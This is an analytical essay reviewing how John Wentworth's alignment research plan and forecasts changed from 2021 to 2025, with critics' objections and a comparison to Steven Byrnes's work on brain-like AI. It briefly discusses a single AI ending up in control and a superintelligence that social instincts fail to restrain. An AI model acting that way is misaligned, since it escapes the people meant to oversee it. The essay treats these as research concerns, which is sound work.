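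It only works if a capable AI has a general-purpose search, one process it can apply to many problems, as a person uses the same planning ability to pack a suitcase and organize a wedding. If an AI's planning consists of thousands of separate habits instead, researchers would have nothing to redirect. Wentworth answers that his theory would still have given people powerful interpretability tools. That is a good reason to do the research, but somebody would then have to find another way to use the tools to align an AI.

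Leaving the target open made the plan more robust but also harder to criticize. The 2021 version fails if an AI can't learn human values correctly. The 2023 version fails on this point only if an advanced AI has no usable concept of anything worth aiming at, which no critic can show until someone can read the AI's concepts.

Wentworth also changed his mind about which mathematics he would need. In 2021 he expected that once he understood abstraction, selection theorems, which are results about what evolution or training tends to produce, would get him most of the way to his goal. By 2023 he thought the right picture for that part of the work came from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many different settings produce the same behaviour. Roughly, it predicts that learning favours solutions that a larger share of the possible settings can produce.

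He said he hadn't worked with the theory's main measure enough to know whether it was any good, and he knew it mostly as a generalization of an older statistic that he considered a poor approximation. Other people were already applying the theory to neural networks, and he was content to leave that to them, so a large part of his 2021 roadmap now depended on their results.

The 2023 version also explains how Wentworth and Lorell checked their theory from day to day. They talked through test cases, such as a simulated solid object that a computer stores first as connected particles and then as a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is. A good theory of abstraction should presumably find the same object in both. When an idea held up in these discussions, they coded a toy example. The coding took days, and working out what to try next took much longer. For the previous couple of months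 they had also been experimenting with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. If that went well, they hoped to turn the work into a simple product and get market feedback.

### 2024: the image editor and the lower odds

In his December 2024 update, Wentworth described how he and Lorell had spent three to four months, starting in late 2023, trying to build an image editor. The project did not go well. They wanted to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them. If the latents matched human concepts, changing one would alter something a person could name, such as the position of someone's head, in a natural way.

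They tried to get from theory to practice quickly by taking the easiest, hackiest option at every step. They expected that either the problem would turn out to be that easy or the failure would give them useful feedback. The editor didn't work very well and they learned little from it, so they came to see the project as "a pretty major mistake". They probably learned little because they had taken so many shortcuts. Any of the shortcuts, or the theory itself, could have been at fault, and they couldn't tell which from the bad pictures.

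A reader asked how this result compared with the image-network experiment that had worked quite well in 2022. Wentworth replied that the earlier network was small and trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and that the two experiments had succeeded to about the same degree. In 2022 he had been satisfied to "move any stuff in any natural way at all", but now he wanted to move one person's head. He had reported roughly the same level of success as good news in one year and as a failure two years later. A higher standard is reasonable for a product, but someone who read only the 2022 post would have thought the method was much closer to being useful than it was.

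The same reader quoted back to Wentworth his 2022 warning about theory running ahead of practice. Wentworth answered that crossing the gap had been about as hard as he expected, and that he worried more about the opposite mistake, that people might learn a great deal about today's networks that doesn't matter for later ones. For instance, if a future model effectively simulates a society of speakers, knowing how a single GPT-style model handles words may reveal little about what the future model does in the world. This is a fair reason to study things besides current networks, but it leaves open how far practice would have to lag before he took his own warning seriously.

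After the image editor, the two went back mostly to theory. They extended natural latents to an idealized reasoner that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. They also proposed a notion of corrigibility and an account of agents that resolved Wentworth's most pressing confusions about what kind of mathematical object human values are. They spent several weeks applying the theory to fluids, without notable results. Engineers currently have to work out themselves which summary quantities a fluid simulation should track at each scale. A tool that used the theory to find those quantities automatically would be a valuable product and a more objective test of the theory than an image editor.

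Wentworth's view of the field had changed more than his view of the theory. Much of his optimism had come from the hope that alignment researchers would soon agree on their questions and tools, and that progress would then accelerate. He had "largely given up on that hope", and thought the probability of a good outcome was definitely below 50%, though he gave no more precise number. He and Lorell now assumed they would have to do more of the work themselves.

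Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this was plausible because he believed working with Lorell had already roughly tripled his own productivity. Both figures are guesses, but they allow a comparison with 2022. If the two were counting on about ten years, they had 30 to 40 years of work left at their current pace. Two years earlier, Wentworth had thought seven years remained. Most of the difference presumably came from no longer expecting other people to do a large share of the work.

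His timelines had split in two, depending on whether models like o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, would reach criticality, the ability to improve themselves autonomously in more than narrow ways. If so, he expected it in two to three years, and a good outcome would probably require people to hand much of the alignment research to AIs. His median guess, about which he was not very confident, was that they wouldn't. In that case, AGI still needed one more advance as big as the transformer and was about ten years away, and an AI winter, a slump in excitement and investment, was likely within the next year or so.

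### 2025: looking for the next foothold

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth kept the 2023 plan but reported that natural latents were no longer his main focus. He called them a "major foothold" on the problem of abstraction, arguably the only rigorous one so far. He thought he and Lorell could probably get a little further with them, but they were now looking for the next foothold and didn't know what it would look like.

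One of their two approaches, territory-first, starts from physical systems and looks for the summaries any observer would need. They already had the Telephone Theorem, which shows that information must be approximately conserved to travel a long way through a system. Natural latents add the requirement that this information be recoverable from many separate parts of the system, just as a thermometer gives roughly the same reading in any corner of a room. This helps identify the quantities that matter, but it leaves open how best to represent them and what laws connect them. It also doesn't provide a way to generate a realistic sample of molecules from a summary such as the temperature.

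In the mind-first approach, researchers would train several different networks on images or video of the real world, look for similarities in how they store what they have learned, and use these to infer the natural abstractions. But they would have to work out how networks represent structure before knowing what structure is there. Wentworth still considered singular learning theory, or something like it, necessary here, but wrote that it didn't directly answer this question. He cited one of their earlier pieces as an example of the kind of result they wanted, though he added that its method was probably not the right one.

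Wentworth had already described nearly the same two approaches in 2023 and hoped they would meet in his grand theorem. By 2025, he had one solid piece of the territory-first approach and considered the other wide open.

He gave neither odds nor timelines in 2025. One reader asked how his timelines had changed and suggested a third possibility that the post doesn't address, in which progress continues but criticality is still about five years away.

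| Year | Alignment target | Odds | Timelines | Main work | Stated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (baseline) | Ambitious value learning | Better than 50/50 | Median 10–15 years | Theory of abstraction | None |
| 2022 | Whichever target an AI can naturally express; human values in the long term | Slightly better than in 2021, no number | 9–14 years; 20–30% on about five | Theory of abstraction, training newcomers | Too many conferences and workshops |
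| 2023 | Chosen after reading the AI's concepts, then retarget the search | None given | None given | Natural latents, experiments with Stable Diffusion | None |
| 2024 | As in 2023 | Definitely below 50% | 2–3 years or about 10 | Image editor, then extensions of natural latents | The image editor |
| 2025 | As in 2023 | None given | None given | Search for the next foothold | None |

### Which forecasts failed

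The forecast about algorithms failed most clearly. In *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that he "actually expect[ed]/hope[d]" to have them ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. A year later, he described this only as a hope, which makes the miss sound smaller. He attributed the miss mainly to spending his time on other things, but the failure in the Game of Life suggests that more time might not have been enough.

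He also missed his three-year deadline for the core theory, which was the end of 2024. At the end of 2025 he was still describing natural latents as the first core piece of a future theory. The miss is instructive because he had judged himself ahead of schedule after the first year. He could tell that results were coming quickly, but to know he was ahead he also had to know how much theory was left, and by his own account the field hadn't settled which questions to ask.

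In 2021, Wentworth expected the whole field to agree on a roadmap and a set of tools by about 2026. He gave up on this with two years to go and didn't revive it in 2025. His fallback prediction was that he would at least have a workable paradigm of his own. This is much harder to judge because he never specified what would count. A critic could point out that nobody has built the abstraction thermometer he described in 2021. A defender could reply that his open questions are far more precise than they were then, and that knowing what to ask is a large part of having a paradigm.

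Wentworth lost hope at the end of the two years he had allowed for the shift, which is good evidence that it hadn't happened. But he had given it a 40% chance, and events with a 40% chance should fail to happen more often than not. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Wentworth gets 0.4² = 0.16, which beats the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. A single forecast is almost no evidence about his calibration, though, and scoring even this one relies on a generous reading of the word "primarily". If a third of alignment researchers had been decoding networks by the end of 2024, two honest judges could have disagreed about whether the shift had happened.

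The AI winter did not arrive, but Wentworth had forecast one only if the excitement about o1 and o3 was overblown, so its absence doesn't by itself make him wrong. Fifteen months after his forecast, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected and become far more popular. By November 2026, there was evidence that progress at one leading company had roughly doubled in speed.

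The absence of a winter should have changed his view of which case he was in. He didn't put numbers on either claim, but suppose he gave the slow case 60%, gave a winter 60% if the slow case was true, and expected no winter in the fast case. The chance of a winter was then only 36%, the slow case without a winter had a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the fast case had 0.40. Without a winter, the probability of the fast case rises from 40% to 0.40 ÷ 0.64, or about 63%, so his best guess switches from ten years to two or three. The reader's third possibility would take some of that probability, since it involves neither a winter nor criticality by 2027. Wentworth published his 2025 update exactly one year after the forecast, when "a year or so" was nearly up, and didn't mention the forecast.

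Wentworth has raised the possibility of another AI winter several times. In 2022 he recalled telling a professor, around 2014 or 2015, that the excitement over deep learning would die down into another winter. He thought this had been basically right until transformers came along. In 2021 he wrote that another winter wouldn't shock him, though he conceded that the reasoning behind such predictions had been doing badly. In 2024 he called one likely if the new models disappointed. Each remark is defensible on its own, but together they suggest a tendency to expect slumps, which Wentworth could correct for.

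Two of his forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. In the fast case, criticality could come as late as the end of 2027. His private eight-year estimate runs to the end of 2029, although he stopped treating it as realistic long before then.

### What dropped out between the posts

Wentworth announced the changes to his target and his odds, but other changes are visible only when the posts are compared. In 2024 he wrote that crossing the theory-practice gap ultimately meant building a product and learning from its users, and that he and Lorell were working on another project with an image generator. The 2025 update mentions neither. Instead, he described feedback from checking how the mathematics applied to ordinary physical systems. He also didn't say whether he and Lorell had found any of the extra productivity they needed to be on track.

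Wentworth may have left the project out because the 2025 post is mostly about the theory, or because he had good reasons to keep unfinished work private. Still, readers can't tell whether the project is going slowly or he has abandoned it, and a planner who drops a subject without comment misses the chance to work out why the earlier expectation was wrong.

The years with no stated mistakes need similar caution. In December 2023 he listed none, but the image work he mentioned hopefully in that post was already turning into the next year's major mistake, which he could only recognize afterwards. He would have caught most of these omissions if he had started each new post by listing last year's forecasts and marking each with its result or "still open", which would have taken perhaps an hour.

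### Whether the 18–24 month rule now applies

Wentworth's rule since 2021 has been to change strategy substantially only when AGI is about 18 to 24 months away. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published an eleven-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it.

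Human researchers still directed the work, so this isn't criticality in Wentworth's sense. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Outsiders also can't check everything, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

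Forecasters still reacted strongly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now consider it likely that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over the best human researchers with no AIs. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance before 2029, and his model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as it now seemed to have done by November. Because they had published these numbers, readers can see how much the report surprised them, which isn't possible with Wentworth's "likely" and "not very confident".

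They wrote less than 14 months before the end of 2027, so by their forecast Wentworth's threshold has already passed. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. That suggests a median in 2028, about 14 to 25 months ahead, which is roughly where the rule takes effect. A deliberate slowdown would add time, and the heads of several leading companies had backed one in principle.

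But the rule depends on Wentworth's own estimate, and his last published one has two peaks. In the fast case, criticality comes between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, so he would have had to switch strategy between the day he published that estimate and the middle of 2026. In the slow case, he can wait until about 2032 or 2033. If he goes by his median, and thinks the slow case slightly more likely, he carries on with theory despite a large chance that the time to switch has already passed. The rule made sense for a single deadline, but with two he also has to decide how likely the early one must be before he acts on it.

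It is also less clear what he would switch to. In 2021, his answer was to polish his algorithms for a few months and then apply them mainly to interpretability. He failed to have those algorithms ready in 2022, and the image editor, his main later attempt to apply the theory, also failed. By 2025 he expected that short timelines would mean leaving some of the research to AIs, but that people would still need to understand enough to tell real progress from "slop", output that looks good but is worthless. He therefore planned to keep working on the foundations "until very late in the game". The 2023 version, to which he directs readers for the full plan, still gives 18 to 24 months, but "very late" gives no specific timeframe.

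Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Wentworth's plan avoids the second fault, and he responds to the first in a two-sentence paragraph in the 2025 post.

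## When the plan changes and the research does not

In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth wrote that he had widened his alignment target beyond ambitious value learning, but that this hadn't changed his day-to-day research. Since then he has changed his mathematical tools more than once and lost much of his optimism about the field, but his 2025 update is still about how to understand abstraction.

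He may, as he says, have chosen his problem so well that it was still worth working on after his goal changed. Or he may have chosen the problem first and written a plan around it, in which case revising the plan was never likely to change his research. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to write a plan, because in the second case planning played no part in choosing the problem.

### Two explanations for the same answer

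The order of events supports Wentworth's explanation. In 2021, a year before he widened the target, he wrote that confusion about abstraction was holding up many other problems, so he didn't invent this reason afterwards to excuse carrying on. If anything, the change made abstraction more relevant, because if the goal is whatever an AI can naturally express in its own concepts, somebody has to find out what those concepts are.

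Wentworth also reported some confirmation in the 2022 update. The theory was still difficult to put into practice, but he found that nearly everything else in the theory of agents had become much easier now that he had a decent working definition of abstraction. Progress on a real bottleneck should have this effect, though he was the only judge of what had become easier.

The dates also fit the less flattering explanation. In their March 2023 critique of Wentworth's research, Erik, Leon and Lawrence wrote that work on natural abstractions had begun over three years earlier, so it began by early 2020, well over a year before the first edition of the plan. They also wrote that Wentworth first developed the theory to test whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. By 2023, they listed four ways the work might help with alignment: it could show which research agendas were promising,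 help define terms such as "agency" and "values", provide a way to judge proposed definitions, and help people interpret neural networks.

The critics found it promising that there were four reasons for working on abstraction. That is promising if each reason alone would have led somebody to work on it. But people also collect reasons for decisions they have already made, and someone with four reasons can give up any one of them without having to reconsider the decision.

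It is acceptable to start with a hunch and work out the reasons later, and Wentworth's hunch may have been excellent. But if so, his choice came from the taste he already had in 2020, and the plan only helped him explain it to other people.

His answer in 2022 barely helps to decide between the two explanations, because it was likely under both. Suppose his research had a 90% chance of staying the same if he had chosen the problem well, and a 95% chance if he had settled on it before planning. Someone who began by giving each explanation 50% would then give the second 0.95 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95), or about 51%.

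### What would have made him stop

The five posts would be much more informative if Wentworth had named in advance a result that would make him give up on abstraction, but he doesn't seem to have done so in any of them. His rule about the last 18 to 24 months before AGI comes closest, but it depends on timelines, and under it he would spend the remaining time applying what he had learned about abstraction.

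He accepts that his smaller ideas may fail. In grokking, a network suddenly begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples. In the 2022 update, he was working on the hypothesis that this is literally a phase change, like water freezing, and he warned that the idea could easily "go out the window in another few weeks". He also planned to derive his next algorithms from a result he called the maxent form. He mentions neither in the 2025 update, where natural latents have become his main foothold and he is already looking for another. He does drop ideas, but each time he replaces them with another approach to the same problem.

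His mind-first approach could test the problem itself. If networks trained separately on the real world had little in common, it would be hard to keep believing that the world largely determines which concepts a mind forms. The evidence that Erik, Leon and Lawrence collected in 2023 was mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal parts, but networks trained on one kind of algebra problem learned different representations even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same order.

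Wentworth could reasonably answer that his theory is about the physical world, not algebra problems, so a planner has to say beforehand which failures would count. For instance, Wentworth could have written that he would stop if five networks of different designs, trained on the same video, shared no recognizable concept of a solid object. Without such a commitment, he can attribute any single failure to something other than his choice of problem, and he may even be right.

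In 2022 he ran two experiments, a failed one in the Game of Life and a more successful one with an image network, then concluded that he had what he needed for now and was "back to being bottlenecked on theory". He went back to theory again after the image editor failed in 2024. If he returns to theory after both success and failure, it's hard to see what experimental result would have changed his direction. He explains that an experiment takes him a few days or perhaps a couple of weeks, while a round of theory takes far longer, so he spends most of his time on theory whatever the experiments show. That explains how he divides his time, but not why the theory has to be about abstraction.

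The answer "It hasn't" was true in 2022, but his research later moved a little toward the new targets. In 2024, he and Lorell reported work on corrigibility and human values that still relied heavily on the same theory.

### What the reviewers of 2023 challenged

Nate Soares was an especially useful judge because he had once had the same hope. Some years earlier, at MIRI, he had independently arrived at the idea that many kinds of minds might need certain concepts, and that people who understood why could shape the concepts an AI forms. He credits Wentworth with adding that these people might also be able to recognize the concepts. Soares's own attempts hadn't worked. In his 2023 review, he was enthusiastic on balance about the direction of Wentworth's research, but thought the technical results didn't support Wentworth's claims about them.

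In one of these results, you start with a collection of variables and repeatedly redraw one at random, given the values of all the others. According to Wentworth, the natural abstraction is whatever information survives this process. He had sketched a proof that, given this information, variables far enough along any sequence provide almost no further information about the rest. Soares worked out that the proof needs infinitely many variables. He also built an example in which the answer for a finite collection doesn't get closer to the infinite answer as the collection grows. He complained that the world has only finitely many windows, so he could learn nothing from the theorem about the concept of a window.

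Soares had a different complaint about another theorem. Roughly, that theorem specifies what form predictions must take when a small summary captures everything an observation tells you about the rest of a system. Soares thought the interesting question was why such small summaries exist so often, but the theorem assumed that one did. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" he hadn't been paying enough attention to.

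Erik, Leon and Lawrence found an assumption that is easier to picture. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a room, either both on the left or both on the right. If you look at one, you know which side the other is on, so the two positions share information. Wentworth's definitions pick out this sort of redundancy. But a physicist could just as well describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. You can tell which side they are on from the midpoint but not from the distance, so the redundancy has disappeared, although nothing in the room has changed.

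Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred way to divide up the world, because things mostly affect what is near them. One of the critics was tentatively sceptical, since physicists often find it natural to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass. The disagreement matters because Wentworth argued in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that the subject determines how it divides into parts, and people have to discover the divisions by looking. If so, part of the discovery must be made before a theory that needs the right division can be used.

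The critics also pointed out that the theory described what information a mind keeps, but not how the mind stores it. Two networks could hold the same facts about a tree in such different forms that a tool for reading one would be useless on the other. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had been working mainly on this problem for the past month.

Later editions dealt with only some of these objections. Natural latents removed the need for infinite systems. But the question of which representations are natural is still on the list of next bottlenecks in the 2025 update, nearly three years after Wentworth agreed that it was missing. The question about summaries also remains partly open. Wentworth explains in 2025 that certain guarantees follow if some information is redundant and also accounts for the connections between parts of a system, but someone still has to work out when a system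 contains such information.

The critics also objected to the slow progress on experiments. They counted three times in 2021, in April, September and December, when Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. Two years after he announced the project, there had been no major test. Wentworth answered that he had run some fairly simple experiments the previous summer, and that the details he hadn't yet worked out were the ones where he couldn't tell whether he was measuring the right thing. His later trouble with the image editor suggests he had a point, since he couldn't tell which shortcut had caused the failure.

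All of this improved the theory, or at least exposed its gaps, and the reviewers identified several assumptions that Wentworth hadn't stated in his plan. But he could accept nearly every objection and keep working on abstraction. Only one challenged his choice of problem. The reviewers compared his argument to saying that nobody should use probability until they have learned measure theory, the branch of mathematics that defines it rigorously. Measure theory helps, but people can do a lot of useful probability without it. Similarly, a theory of abstraction might help to define an agent or a value, but it doesn't have to come first.

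Wentworth replied that people must first try and fail to build a theory of agents themselves. If that is true, very few people could tell him he is wrong. Anyone qualified would have spent years on the problem and might by then be as attached to it as he is. Soares is about as close to a qualified outsider as anyone is likely to find. He thought the problem was interesting and worth somebody's time, which supports Wentworth's choice, but he didn't say that the rest of alignment has to wait for it.

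There may also have been fewer outside judges. One of the three critics later had the impression that people discussed natural abstractions much less than in 2023. The critic suggested that Wentworth was writing less about the subject and no longer mentoring in MATS, and that newer kinds of safety research had attracted attention.

### Objections to the 2025 update

In comments on the 2025 update, some readers questioned whether Wentworth should be looking for a general theory of abstraction at all. One accused him of leaping from a few particular cases straight to the most general principles, a mistake that Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher of science, saw in the followers of Aristotle. Bacon wanted people to move gradually from particular cases to modest generalizations, and only then to broader ones. The reader, who had spent about five months studying language and orcas,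 thought it would be better to start by studying particular words, each in a lot of detail, and then compare similar words.

Wentworth checks his mathematics against ordinary physical systems, but the main worked example in the 2025 post is a gas, one of the best-behaved systems in physics. A theory that fits gases and circuits may not fit concepts like "promise" or "joke". If the Baconian reader is right, Wentworth should substantially change his daily work, so this objection is much more serious than the one about missing finite theorems.

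The same reader, who had complained that Wentworth was making little progress for someone nearly on track, also asked for concrete evidence that natural latents would help people point an AI at a goal. Another reader doubted that a definitive theory of concepts was near, guessing that at least 10,000 people in history had each added as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell had, and that most of the work was still to come. On this view, looking for the formula for good concepts is like looking for the formula for a strong economy. The Baconian reader strongly disagreed if this meant that 10,000 existing contributions were on Wentworth's level, and ranked his work on the philosophy of alignment third, behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Douglas Hofstadter's. The sceptic could have been persuaded to accept 1,000 but probably not 100, and still placed Wentworth in the top ten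 for publicly displayed understanding of alignment. These numbers are guesses, but if even 1,000 contributions of similar size have left most of the work undone, a few more are unlikely to finish it.

A shorter exchange questioned an assumption in Wentworth's list of next steps. He wonders why nearly all technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to charts of which task depends on which, consist of boxes connected by lines, and whether this is a general property of natural abstractions. A reader suggested that people draw them because human minds can't keep track of many causes at once. For example, methanol freezes at −98°C, and a computer simulation can reproduce that figure, but nobody draws a diagram to explain why it isn't −96°C, because the diagram would need countless arrows in every direction. If this is right, the diagrams reflect a human limitation, and a superintelligence might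 have no use for them. Another reader thought that rougher rules, together with the freezing points of other molecules, might explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −108°C, so perhaps simple diagrams capture something real at lower precision.

Wentworth had also written that singular learning theory gives the right mental picture of how a network learns. One reader objected that the basic version describes a learner that can compare every possible setting of the network, while real training only makes small changes to the current setting. The reader gave an example but warned that they hadn't worked out the mathematics properly. If a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place, small changes need something like e^(1000c) steps to find it, where c is a constant that depends on the training method. If the solution instead consists of groups of parts that are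 each useful alone, and the largest group has 50 parts, the number falls to about e^(50c). With c at 0.1, the first solution takes roughly 10⁴³ steps and the second takes about 150. The concepts a network learns may therefore depend on which ones it can reach gradually, as well as on which ones fit the world.

The longest argument was about retargeting the search. The sceptic of the 10,000 contributions thought that changing a mind's values by a small edit made no sense, because values are spread messily through the whole mind, in habits, principles and ways of settling conflicts between them. A second reader answered that people can easily plan for goals they don't hold. If you imagine having completely different aims, your plans for them aren't much worse than your plans for your own. This suggests that the ability to plan is separate from the goals, at least for short periods, so an edit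 might keep somebody planning for the other goals indefinitely.

The sceptic accepted this for ten minutes but not for a lifetime. Suppose a clever person will be alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and you want to edit them at the start so that they spend much of that time on one unsolved problem in number theory. Eventually they will wonder why they are doing it. You can't remove the ability to ask, because they need the same ability to decide which special cases and related problems to study. You could plant a false memory that rescuers will come when they solve the problem, but that would work only if the arrangement seemed reliable, and then you might as well set it up for real. After a few hours' thought, the sceptic still considered the edit "cursed" but was somewhat more optimistic about it.

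Wentworth had already said in 2023 that retargeting needs an AI with one general-purpose search. The sceptic found a step Wentworth had left out, which is that the search's target must also control what the AI does over the long run. For example, asking a person a question can redirect their search for ten minutes, but that search has very little influence on what they want from life.

Even if the sceptic were entirely right, Wentworth's research wouldn't necessarily change. He could give up retargeting, just as he stopped treating value learning as the only target, and say that people need to understand abstraction for whatever they try next.

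### Whether publishing makes it harder to change

Wentworth may also find it harder to change problems because he has defended this one in public every year. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) had business students play an executive with research money to spend. Some chose which of two company divisions should receive $10 million, while others were told that somebody else had chosen. All of them then learned how the company had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had made the first choice and seen it go badly gave the same division about $13 million on average, compared with roughly $9 million in the other groups.

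Responsibility for the earlier decision seems to explain why students gave the struggling division more money. Doing so might have been sensible, but students who saw the same bad results after somebody else's choice didn't do it. We have no such comparison for Wentworth. Soares had a similar idea, failed to make it work and turned to other things, but the two tried different approaches, and Soares may have given up too early.

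Writing down an opinion can also make people stick to it. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, had students judge the lengths of lines while hearing other people give wrong answers. Students who had first written down and signed their own answer gave in to the group much less than students who had kept it in their heads. They were right to hold out in this experiment. A published plan could likewise keep a researcher from dropping a good problem whenever the field's fashions change, but it would work just as well to keep them from dropping a bad one.

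The timing of the explanation also matters. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to well-informed people whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves tend to spend the effort on defending what they said. LessWrong readers are well informed, but Wentworth had been working on abstraction since at least early 2020, so he had already formed his opinion when he wrote the first edition.

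Still, he admits mistakes in public more readily than most researchers do. In his yearly updates, he reported mistakes such as ignoring corrigibility and building the image editor. He also told Erik, Leon and Lawrence that he had been overexcited when he described one of his claims as basically proven. Soares remembers him changing his mind mid-conversation, which Soares calls rare.

That conversation was about Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents are, because a market will turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose a stranger offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The stranger then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses. Each would have been $2 richer if they had accepted both deals. Soares pointed out that two sufficiently capable people would see this and agree to take both. Wentworth appeared to accept the point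 once Soares had made it this concrete.

So publishing hasn't made him generally stubborn. But his admissions concern targets, forecasts, projects and theorems, and he could make all of them without questioning whether abstraction was the right problem. He may have nothing to admit on that point because he chose well, but if he is escalating, this is the mistake he is least likely to notice. A planner in this position could write down what result, by what date, would count against the problem, and ask somebody who didn't choose the problem to judge whether it had happened. In Staw's experiment, the students who had inherited the decision had no trouble cutting their losses.

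## How other researchers' plans changed

Wentworth has revised his goals and his odds but kept working on abstraction. Steven Byrnes, by contrast, has held the same view of where the danger will come from since 2019, when he was blogging about AI safety as a hobby, but at the start of 2025 he set aside his main research project for a harder one.

Byrnes expects that someone will eventually build an AI that learns the way the human brain does. He thinks the brain uses a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it reward, and a reward function sets the rules for what earns reward. He thinks the human reward function includes innate drives such as hunger, along with social instincts such as compassion. The developers of a brain-like AI will have to write a reward function too, and Byrnes expects that they won't know what to put in it. He wants good answers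 to be in the published research when they look for them.

### Byrnes from 2022 to 2025

In December 2022, Byrnes described how he would work out what human social instincts are. He would propose theories detailed enough to write as rough computer code, read what neuroscientists knew about the hypothalamus and brainstem, and try to match the theories to that knowledge. If several theories survived, somebody would have to run experiments. He suspected this would be impossible, because the experiments might only work on people and nobody could do them on people. But he thought several plausible theories would still be much better than none.

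He skipped the review at the end of 2023, so part of the record comes from what he wrote a year later.

| Year | What he said he would do | What he reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Spend about 45% of his time on social instincts, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach | One advance late in the year, a specific guess about an innate drive to feel liked or admired |
| 2024 | No published plan | A sketch of how several social instincts might work in the brain |
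| 2025 | Think about the big picture of AI safety, then probably return to social instincts; turn some blog posts into a journal paper | Direct work on technical alignment, with three more posts on social instincts |

The 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* explains how the sketch came about. Byrnes had long had a vague idea that social instincts depend on the brain briefly simulating someone else's feelings, but he had no worked example until the drive to feel liked gave him one. He then got stuck because he didn't understand social status, so he spent early 2024 studying it and replaced an older post he now considered flawed. Most of the leads he followed afterwards were dead ends. By the end of the year, his theory also covered compassion and spite, which to his surprise seemed to share a mechanism.

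Although he listed plenty of gaps in the sketch, he put the project on hold and decided to return to it only after thinking hard about what he wanted from it for AI safety. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he explained that he had sensed "diminishing returns" from puzzling over neuroscience and that it was time to apply what he knew to alignment.

He found the new work much less pleasant, comparing his research in 2024 to zipping down a street and his research in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. He noted that neuroscientists have already collected a lot of evidence and that a question about the brain is guaranteed to have an answer, while neither is true of aligning a brain-like AI. In 2022, he had given the guaranteed answer as a reason for choosing the neuroscience project, because it made the problem tractable. By 2025, he no longer thought the project was the best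 use of his time, though the guaranteed answer helped explain why he had enjoyed it.

This is better evidence of good judgement than anything in Wentworth's revisions, because Byrnes left work that was going well. All three of his reviews open with a saying about the danger of "succeeding at something that doesn't really matter", and here he seems to have acted on it. It's less clear that the yearly review caused the change. He might have switched anyway after finishing the sketch, and he had already paused the neuroscience when he wrote the 2024 review.

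He also remembered his plan as tidier than it was. In 2025, he wrote that applying his knowledge directly to alignment had been his plan for the year, "and that's what I did". A year earlier, he had expected to start with broader questions, some of them about how to write a reward function, and then return to neuroscience. He did write more about social instincts, but mainly to find out what an AI with similar instincts would do. He seems to have dropped the journal paper without comment, although he put his introductory series on a preprint server as a 200-page PDF. The differences are small, and readers can find them only because he published the earlier plan.

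In 2022, he also hoped to write a follow-up to a post on whether people with well-behaved AIs could defend the world against dangerous ones. In 2025, he was still undecided about whether to change the original. He had started working on the related question of what happens when many powerful AIs exist at once, but ended up with a lot of notes and "much lingering confusion". By then he more strongly expected a single AI to end up in control, which would make the question irrelevant, so he gave up on it for now. He said what he had dropped and why, which Wentworth didn't do for his image generator project.

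### The beliefs Byrnes kept

Byrnes has had two general approaches to alignment in mind since at least 2022. Developers could give an AI particular desires, such as wanting to follow the law, or a reward function based on human social instincts. After a year of direct work on both, he thought each had severe problems that might be unsolvable, and he had no better idea.

His largest worry about social instincts is that they may make people behave well only under certain conditions. Humans think at human speed and live among other humans who can stop them, and neither would be true of a superintelligence. He had seen part of this problem in 2022, when he wrote that an AI with human-like drives might still need a human-like upbringing to acquire human-like goals. By 2025, he worried that the AI might need the right surroundings for as long as it was running.

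A reader had raised a similar objection under the 2022 post, arguing that if people behave well mostly because they fear punishment, the same instincts may do little to restrain an AI that nobody can punish. Byrnes replied that he had no strong opinion on whether power would corrupt a good person, but that developers could leave envy and the drive for status out of an AI. He doesn't say whether the exchange influenced him, though the reader's objection pointed toward what he described three years later as his main concern.

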